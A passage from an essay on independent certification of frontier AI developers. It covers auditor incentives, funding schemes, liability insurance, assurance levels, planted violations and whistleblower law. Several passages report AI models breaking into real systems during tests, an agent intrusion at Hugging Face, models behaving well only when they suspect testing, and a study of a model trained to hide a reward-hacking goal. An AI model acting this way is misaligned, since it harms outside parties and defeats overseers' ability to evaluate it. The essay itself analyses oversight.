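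Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in about 29% of readings. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges measured the same chimneys and found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough to comply but high enough to be plausible.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This is the study's most useful detail for certification in general, because it separates hidden effort from hidden information. The same auditors became more honest when their income stopped depending on the client's goodwill, so Gujarat did not need to find more honest ones.

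Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

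The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks, and without back-checks an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. Two years may be too short to tell whether the people doing the back-checks would start colluding with the auditors.

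### What the state supplied

Much of this work did not require officials. Academics drew the lots and raised the money, and colleges took the second readings. An industry body or a charity could do the same for AI developers.

The audits relied on the state's power to enforce them. A court had made them obligatory, and a plant that filed none could lose its water and electricity. The regulator wrote to tell the plants that the new rules applied to them. It could also disqualify a dishonest auditor and punish a plant for what an honest one reported. Without those powers, a plant that disliked its assigned auditor could have hired a more lenient one, and a plant that received an accurate but unfavorable report could have withheld it. Even with them, around three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them.

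Frontier developers could bind themselves by contract to accept a randomly assigned certifier. This would work as long as no developer wanted to leave. A developer with something to hide is the most likely to want to, and it would lose little by leaving unless its customers minded.

### Bigger names, and more of them

Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling cheap reports. A large, well-known certifier has more to lose, and a disappointed client has few alternatives if there are only a few such certifiers. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests concentration is not enough without oversight.

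Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's did not follow until 1974, so for four years the two leading agencies rated the same bonds while being paid by different parties. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared their ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While Standard & Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

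Standard & Poor's ratings went up only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because the expected fee was large or the borrower was weak. The earlier ratings might simply have been too harsh, but this pattern makes that explanation less likely. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, in which the ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

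Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 crash, banks could take a package of loans to another rating agency if the first would not give it the top rating. He points out that the government had certified these agencies, much as it would license AI verifiers.

Vehicle testing is a case with many certifiers instead of a few. In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions, and drivers want their cars to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more of the cars they tested and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. An earlier study of Californian tests, Thomas Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), found that drivers were 30%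 more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

Both studies were observational, so garages with many rivals may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully control for. Still, the garages' behaviour matches what the worked example predicts. New York also restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

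AI certification seems closer to exhaust tests than to bond ratings in terms of who is harmed when the certifier is lax. A bond investor loses money if the rating is wrong, but a driver whose dirty engine passes the test loses nothing, because other people breathe the fumes. Poor weight security also harms mostly other people, so neither the developer nor the hospital has much reason to want a strict certifier.

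### How AI evaluators live

METR has gone further than most certifiers to avoid taking money from the companies it examines. It runs on donations, reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and now refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. METR's head, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. In the same post, Barnes said METR had to compete for staff with the developers, who were offering "skyrocketing" pay.

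METR still accepts extensive free use of the developers' models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some developers' employees, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In a widely read post, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends indirectly on Anthropic shares through two foundations connected with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. METR's published list of supporters, which is not exhaustive, names neither foundation. Moskovitz has said that he does not personally benefit from the shares. Whether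 or not the allegation is true, an evaluator that wants to be free of developers' money would need to check what its donors own.

Dependence on one donor carries a different risk, which is that the donor could stop giving. The research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own benchmarks, lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (Epoch AI, *Support us*). A donor of that size has no obvious reason to want lenient evaluations.

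Commercial certifiers have more familiar conflicts. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR found that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. A harsh safety report could damage the larger relationship, even if Anthropic made no threats.

### Being let back in

METR's case suggests that payment may matter less than access. An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose its access, and without access it has little to evaluate. In the worked example, the $10 million would represent the value the evaluator places on its next visit. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, that value could easily exceed a fee.

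Evaluators admit to this worry, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly. She has heard them say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand, and she was arguing for regulation.

Better evidence comes from METR's investigation, with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by the findings and said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. An evaluator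 this candid is probably not hiding much, but METR still considered how OpenAI would react to the report, even though it had accepted no fee from the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants a legal mandate for outside evaluations that also sets how extensive they must be. Changing how certifiers are paid would not reduce the companies' bargaining power if they could still refuse entry.

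### Putting the money in one pot

The most popular reform is for developers to pay into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives a fairly detailed version, in which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this contribution at $10 million to $50 million, which is in the same range as what large American companies pay their accountants. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also rotate assessors among companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

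In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer, and warns of "evaluator shopping". It also suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. This is close to the Gujarat design, but the framework's basic requirement is only that a developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, which leaves the choice with the developer.

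A fund would remove the reward for being more lenient than other certifiers, but the industry would still share an interest in gentle reports. If six companies ran the fund, an evaluator would have one large client instead of six smaller ones, and no other client to turn to if it displeased them all. The companies might want stricter checks as a group than each would want for itself, but like the SRO in Núñez Errázuriz's game, they would also have an interest in hiding what the evaluators found. How well the fund works would therefore depend largely on who appoints its board and whether contributors can stop paying. Collecting several years' contributions in advance would give the companies less leverage over evaluators.

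Scholl objects instead that random assignment ends the competition for clients that is supposed to make licensed verifiers invent better tests. This is a real drawback, though Gujarat's accuracy bonus suggests a way to reduce it. Auditors there could not compete for plants, but they could earn 50% more than the worst performers for accurate readings. A fund could likewise give more work to evaluators whose findings held up when someone repeated the tests. It would need a reliable way to judge their work, which is harder for audits of a developer's security practices than for pollution readings.

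Nothing apart from some antitrust risk prevents the companies from setting this up on their own, but history is discouraging. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Credit ratings had changed partially in 2008, when New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to require payment upfront. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that, as of October 2026, nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators the companies had promised to bring in.

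Buyers could pay instead, as bond investors once did. A group of hospital chains could hire a certifier together and write their contracts to require that developers give it access, with no regulator involved. But each hospital would prefer to let another hospital pay for the certificate and then use the results.

### An insurer with something to lose

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the law should require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, instead of relying on licensed verifiers. The developer would still choose and pay its certifier, but that certifier would be the insurer, which would lose money when it was wrong. The insurer would assess the developer, perhaps through an independent evaluator, and could refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem.

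Suppose a policy covers $2 billion of damage that thieves might do with stolen weights. An inspection costs the insurer $5 million, and the repairs it leads to cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. That saves $20 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer has good reason to pay for the inspection, though no hospital would have. Because liability insurance pays the strangers whom a developer harms, it gives the insurer a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders such as the power company.

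Insurance might also help evaluators get access. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, but if it needs insurance to operate, it cannot turn away every insurer. A developer that refuses to show its security logs can expect to pay more for cover.

Defenders of licensed verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American body whose mark appears on electrical goods. Weil replies that its history better supports the case for insurance. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electricity because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this arrangement survives because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones at risk from them. He thinks American car insurance is a better model for AI. Car insurers pay for harm to strangers, so they fund an institute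 that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

### When insurers would check

Weil argues that making an insurer bear risk can lead to good verification only if four conditions hold. Insurance has to be compulsory, because a developer that could never pay for a huge disaster has little reason to insure against one. The developer must keep part of each loss, or it will become careless once it is insured. The insurer needs enough capital to pay claims. Courts also have to hold developers liable, so this kind of insurance fits badly with Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits.

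Claims must also be frequent enough that a careless insurer loses money. If the only claims came from rare catastrophes, its carelessness would go unnoticed for at least as long as a careless verifier's. An insurer that never inspected its clients and undercharged for the risk could look more efficient than its competitors for years, and developers would prefer it. Weil expects competition to produce accurate prices for harms that are reasonably likely, but does not claim this for the rarest harms.

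The largest losses are a harder problem, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. If an extra $50 million of testing would cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would be worth $500 million a year to the possible victims. But if the insurer's loss is capped at $20 billion, which Trout estimates is roughly the limit of commercial cover, the testing is worth only $10 million a year to the insurer, which will not pay for it. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

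Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to reward developers for independent assessments, but they warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, whereas car accidents are mostly local. An insurer can survive thousands of car crashes because they do not all happen at once, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from every hospital that runs it on the same day.

### Replies on catastrophe

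Weil's main reply is that the same precautions would reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. These include better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring. The argument is persuasive for weight security, since thieves may use a stolen model for small crimes long before anyone uses it for a large one. It is weaker for the risk that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon. That risk might lead to no claims until it led to one too large to pay, so an insurer would have little reason to test for it.

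He would also increase the amount of money at stake. American law requires the operators of all licensed nuclear reactors to contribute after an accident at any one of them. AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe in the same way, which would give each a reason to watch the others. A government backstop, like the one for terrorism insurance, could cover losses beyond that. It would mainly help victims, because insurers have no financial reason to prevent losses they know the government will cover.

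Weil also proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. If a developer's carelessness created a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss but did only minor damage, the award would be about $5 billion, which some companies could pay. Courts would have to estimate the 1%, and two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

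Insurers lack past losses from which to price AI risk, but Weil points out that they also lacked them when they first covered satellites and nuclear reactors, and that they charged more when they were less certain of the risk. Annual policies could also keep up with fast-changing models, since a new frontier training run or a release of open weights would prompt a fresh assessment.

The state would have a smaller job than supervising verifiers. Legislators would have to make the insurance compulsory and set the minimum cover, and regulators would have to make sure that insurers could pay. Neither task requires much knowledge of AI. For the risks that premiums do not reflect, Weil wants targeted public oversight and a duty on insurers to publish their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. A government would still need its own experts for these risks, which are the ones that worry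 people most about frontier AI.

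## Can a diligent review be told from a nominal one?

An insurer, a licensing agency, a common fund or the hospital would find its work much easier if it could measure how hard a certifier had looked. In Núñez Errázuriz's game, an SRO will spend up to 90 a year on diligence if buyers can see it, but only 18.9 if they see nothing except occasional leaks. Much of the case for a public regulator depends on that difference. If a hospital could tell from two certificates which certifier had done the work, it could pay more for the better one, and a regulator would have less to uncover. The power company would still need somebody to protect its interests, since no hospital would pay for that.

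### The conditions of a review

Outsiders cannot watch a review, but a certifier can tell them which records it could open, how many people it sent and for how long, whom it interviewed, what the developer could remove from the report, and whether a second team repeated any of the work.

These facts can prove that a review was nominal, but not that it was diligent. SecureBio had four days with Astra, so nobody spent 20 days on that evaluation. If OpenAI had allowed 20 days, readers still would not have known how SecureBio used them.

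AEF-1, the voluntary standard behind the 20-day figure, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It helps buyers mainly as a benchmark, because "four days" means little to a hospital administrator who doesn't know what is normal. But a developer can ignore the standard, and an evaluator that refuses to work below the minimum may lose its access.

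The right to publish matters as much as time. Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier, and six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (October 2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

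A hospital that knows an evaluator's tier can better interpret a lack of published findings. A lowest-tier evaluator may publish nothing because it found nothing or because Anthropic refused permission, but if METR publishes nothing, a veto is not the reason.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and whatever they don't reach will go unreviewed.

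A small team may cover less, but it can still learn a lot from a good sample. Suppose 5% of the permissions a developer has granted to handle its model weights broke its own rules. A certifier that checked 50 of them at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. The certifier would have to draw the sample itself, since a developer that chose the 50 could leave out the violations. A buyer would learn more from a certificate that gave the sample size and named who drew the sample than from one that gave only the number of reviewers.

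### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues try to put such information into a form buyers can use with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much an auditor had to take on trust from the developer and how much of the company the auditor examined. The third column of the table follows from those descriptions.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong | Feasible now? |
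|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the developer and mainly assesses a particular system | Weak security or poor decisions elsewhere in the company | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and considers risks across the company | Careful concealment by the developer | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
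| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The most determined deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | Mistakes or idleness by the auditor | No |

The hospital's certificate covers company practices, so AAL-1 would not be enough. At AAL-2, the auditor would look at governance records, interview staff and compare their answers with the files. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the assumptions behind its findings, and each finding to lapse once those assumptions fail. A correct conclusion can become misleading within weeks if the developer changes its model, so even a diligent review may be of little use to a hospital that reads it a year later.

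The scale addresses the developer's honesty much better than the certifier's. An auditor could have all the access AAL-2 requires, read a tenth of the material, and still label its report "AAL-2". The plan therefore includes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The scale would help private buyers most if a partly public body backed it.

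### What METR saw and what it could show

METR's October 2026 review is a good test of how much readers can learn from a conscientious certifier. It covered the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw only the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its more generous terms for evaluators. After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made small changes but kept all their conclusions.

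The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

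That last finding shows that a certifier can add useful information even when it cannot publish its evidence. Readers of the public report alone would have thought too well of Anthropic's monitoring. The review lets them learn that the monitoring was weaker than the report suggested, though not how much weaker, and they have to take its examples on trust.

The critical tone suggests that METR was not trying to please Anthropic, but it doesn't show how carefully METR checked the report. Findings that require checking the details are better evidence of diligence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of models automating research. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also judged the evidence in the report inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its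 own tests. METR published both its original review and a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the review had changed.

METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a much larger project. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR held about 15 interviews and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 11 weeks, that staffing amounts to roughly six months of one person's work. METR studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

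Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa (2026) quotes METR's warning in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

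Anthropic removed nothing from the light review but most of the best evidence from the deep one, so a reader who took fewer redactions as a sign of a better review would rank the two projects the wrong way round. This is probably common, because a more thorough certifier finds more that the developer has good reason to keep secret.

A plain statement of whether redactions matter helps readers judge a review. METR's spring report on four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers know that this report leaves out little of importance and that the November report leaves out a lot.

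Redactions can also hide how close a developer is to one of its own limits. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two, and without METR the public would have had only that wording. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its review of that section, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

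Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

The argument for confidentiality is reasonable for research methods, and for an open security hole until the developer closes it. But it leaves open how outsiders can judge the certifier. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a general verdict, outsiders will struggle to tell whether they investigated well, and developers will find it easier to hire friendly evaluators. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which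 came with an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code used for the analysis.

Cotra has a more basic doubt about certification. She thinks developers' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for an auditor to verify, and she would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do. Her doubt applies less to the hospital's certificate, because it concerns questions with definite answers, such as whether a developer revoked a former employee's access or ran the tests its framework requires.

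### Doing the work twice

A second team can check a certifier by repeating part of its work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This team can read the developer's confidential material, so secrecy need not prevent the check. But the team needs the developer's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary.

A second look can find incidents that a first review missed, as Anthropic discovered by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while collecting files to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts,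 examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious.

The first search could have been honest and still left a gap, because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to look through the files. The gap came to light because METR was about to see the files, so the prospect of a check helped before METR had read anything.

Transcripts and logs are easy to examine again because they stay the same. A certifier's other work is harder to repeat. A manager who has already answered one set of questions will be better prepared for the next, and the developer may have replaced the model.

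Two honest teams can also get different results by chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If every run had the same chance of this happening, an evaluator who ran the test five times would see nothing wrong 31% of the time. With 20 runs, that falls to about 1%. The number of runs is therefore one of the more useful facts a certifier can publish, and a single disagreement between two evaluators is weak evidence that either lacked diligence.

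Repeating a test helps less when the model can tell that it is being tested. Models often suspect this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that they may do so more than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may keep doing so for 20 more runs. Extra testing then adds less to the chance of finding a problem, and a diligent tester and an idle one may both report finding nothing. Checks on company practices avoid this problem because an auditor can read a server log without changing what it records.

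### Violations planted on purpose

Even a perfect second team has trouble telling a diligent certifier from an idle one when the developer is careful. If there was nothing to find, both certifiers will have reported nothing, and the second team will confirm both reports. The miscounted survey answer was evidence of METR's diligence only because Anthropic had made a mistake.

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a solution to this problem. The principal secretly asks the agent to misbehave now and then, and pays the monitor according to whether its report matches what the principal asked for. The monitor never knows when there is something to find, so it has to look every time.

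Suppose a group of hospitals runs a certification scheme in which a thorough review costs the certifier $500,000 more than a nominal one and always finds a violation if there is one.

1. Before one review in ten, picked at random, the group secretly asks the developer to plant a violation, such as a record of a former employee's login that nobody closed.
2. The certifier does its review without knowing whether there is a plant.
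3. The group pays the certifier $6 million for reporting a plant and charges it $1 million for a false alarm.

A diligent certifier earns an average of $600,000 per review from plants, which leaves it $100,000 ahead after the extra cost of diligence. A certifier that skips the work and reports no violations gains nothing. One that skips the work and always reports a violation also earns $600,000 on average, but pays $900,000 for false alarms. Diligence is therefore the best choice even if the developer never commits a violation of its own, and a developer that knows the certifier always looks has good reason not to commit one.

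A simple bounty for finding violations fails here, as it does in Bova and colleagues' model, because a certifier reviewing a careful developer has no violations to find and so earns nothing. Rahman proves that planted violations can be as rare as the principal likes if the reward grows to match. But somebody has to pay that reward, and if the hospitals planted a violation in only one review in 100, the reward would have to be more than $50 million.

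Buyers could avoid such large rewards by planting several small faults in every review and publishing how many the certifier found. In the opening example, the diligent certifier finds 80% of violations and the lax one finds 10%. With five planted faults, the diligent certifier has a 94% chance of finding at least three, and the lax one has less than a 1% chance. One such review would come close to settling whether the certifier was diligent, while ten years without a public violation left the hospital only 51% confident that it was.

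The scheme depends on secrecy, but a developer that prefers a lax certifier can tell the certifier where the planted faults are, and both will look excellent. To prevent this, the organiser would have to deal with a few trusted people inside the company, or plant some faults without telling the managers who work with the certifier. The organiser should also plant misleading records rather than real weaknesses, because thieves might find a real weakness first. Certifiers might also learn to recognise planted faults and look for little else.

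An insurer, a common fund or a large customer could arrange all this by contract. A public agency would have the advantage of being able to penalise a developer that revealed which faults were planted. The agency would need far less expertise to run such a test than to repeat the audit, though its staff would have to know enough to invent believable faults.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran a similar test with a model instead of company records. They trained the model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. They asked four teams that did not know the aim to investigate the model. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and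 read its answers, and it did not discover the aim.

Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that a certifier's score can reflect its access as well as its diligence. Nothing suggests that the fourth team was less diligent than the others. If a developer gives one certifier the training data and another only the finished model, the second will miss more plants however hard it works. A fair comparison needs equal access, or at least a published note of what each certifier could see. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than a certifier on a routine visit to a company that has always passed.

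### Leaks from inside

Certifiers do not yet routinely face planted violations, so buyers still rely heavily on insiders who are willing to talk. In Núñez Errázuriz's game, an SRO has no reason to be diligent unless there is some chance of a leak, and such insiders are one source of that chance.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the bill itself. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

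These whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude a salesperson who happens to learn that the company skipped a test, and a junior auditor at the certifier who knows that the team signed off on logs it never opened. The auditor is the person best placed to expose a nominal review, but a more general whistleblower statute may not protect them either, because skimping on a voluntary audit may not break any law that such a statute covers.

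The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, is broader in two useful ways. It would protect not only employees but also contractors, who might include an outside auditor's staff. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, such as badly guarded model weights.

Both measures mainly help information reach managers and officials. The hospital learns nothing unless an official publishes a finding or takes visible action. Such a law therefore raises the leak probability more where a regulator will act on the information than where only a company's own board receives it, as under the White House accord.

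Incident reporting has a similar limit. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries will be anonymous. A skipped test is not an incident, so a developer can be careless for years and have nothing to report. But a regulator could use the reports to decide which reviews to examine first, for example if a developer had an incident in June in an area that its certifier had passed in May.

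What employees see happen to colleagues may matter more to them than legal protection. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week of October 2026 that David Robinson resigned. Thezvi sees the episode as further evidence of a poor safety culture, but also describes the company as "feeling forced" to dismiss them, so it may have had reasons other than a wish to silence them. Mishandling confidential information can be a legitimate ground for dismissal, but an employer can also use it as an excuse.

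The difference matters for certification because OpenAI's other employees will draw their own conclusions. If they believe, even mistakenly, that the three lost their jobs for raising concerns, fewer of them will speak to an auditor or regulator. A company's denial is unlikely to persuade them, and the dismissed employees have their own interests to defend. A court or agency that could demand the personnel files and question both sides would have a better chance of establishing what happened.

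## What happened when other industries added public oversight

Auditors, chemical companies, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and aircraft makers all had private checks on their work long before AI developers did. Public bodies now oversee some of these checkers. Researchers disagree about whether a public regulator makes private checkers work harder, takes over their work, or changes little except the paperwork.

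Governments usually act just after a scandal, when frightened companies would have become more careful anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore credit the regulator with improvements caused by the scandal. The better studies try to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of the scandal.

### Auditors who reviewed each other

Financial auditing is the closest test case, because auditors certify company accounts and investors cannot see how thoroughly they checked. According to *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), American policy began with a hands-off approach, then let the profession regulate itself on negotiated terms, and finally established independent oversight by law. Congress created the PCAOB in that last stage.

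Before that, auditors reviewed other audit firms under a programme run by their professional institute. Every three years, outside accountants interviewed a firm's staff, read a sample of its working papers and published an opinion on its quality controls. The firm could choose another firm to review it, as long as the two did not review each other.

Critics called this system "clubby". Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 opinions from 1997 to 2003 to test whether they had any value. They counted how many publicly traded clients each firm gained or lost in the following year.

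| Reviewer's opinion | Audit firms | Average net change in clients | Firms that lost clients on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% | 6% |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 29% |

Clients seem to have been responding to the opinions rather than leaving bad firms for other reasons. The opinions did not match firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before publication, and clients responded to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whose audited accounts the SEC found seriously misleading.

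This is the best evidence for private certification without a public regulator. The reviewers reported weaknesses at more than half of the firms, unlike the SRO in Núñez Errázuriz's game, which hides whatever it finds. Buyers also reacted, though far less than in the game, where one exposure drives them all away. Most firms that received the worst opinions had no net loss of clients.

The results also support the worry about who picks the certifier. Reviewers that competed with the firm they reviewed were harsher than those that did not, and firms chose a single other firm as their reviewer in 914 of the 1,001 cases. Teams appointed by the professional institute were also harsher, but they conducted only 14 reviews.

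The study's main weakness is that it leaves out Arthur Andersen. Hilary and Lennox excluded the firm because its review finished as the scandal at its client Enron was breaking. Half of the firms in the sample had 25 staff or fewer, and the typical one had a single client with publicly traded shares. The study therefore shows that peer reviewers could tell good small firms from bad ones, but it provides much less evidence about the very large firms whose failures worried Congress. Frontier AI has a few very large developers, and a failed review of one of them could matter more than hundreds of good reviews elsewhere.

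The reviewers also looked at procedures and documents but did not directly test whether the audits had reached the right conclusions, so a firm with tidy files could hide poor work.

### How investors responded to the public inspector

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB. Its inspectors examine individual audits and a firm's quality controls. They inspect the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. The PCAOB can also punish firms. Companies with publicly traded shares provide most of its money, and the SEC oversees it.

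Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once the inspections began. They measured how much a company's share price moved in the three days around its earnings announcement, relative to how far the earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. Investors who trust the figures more should react more strongly to the same surprise.

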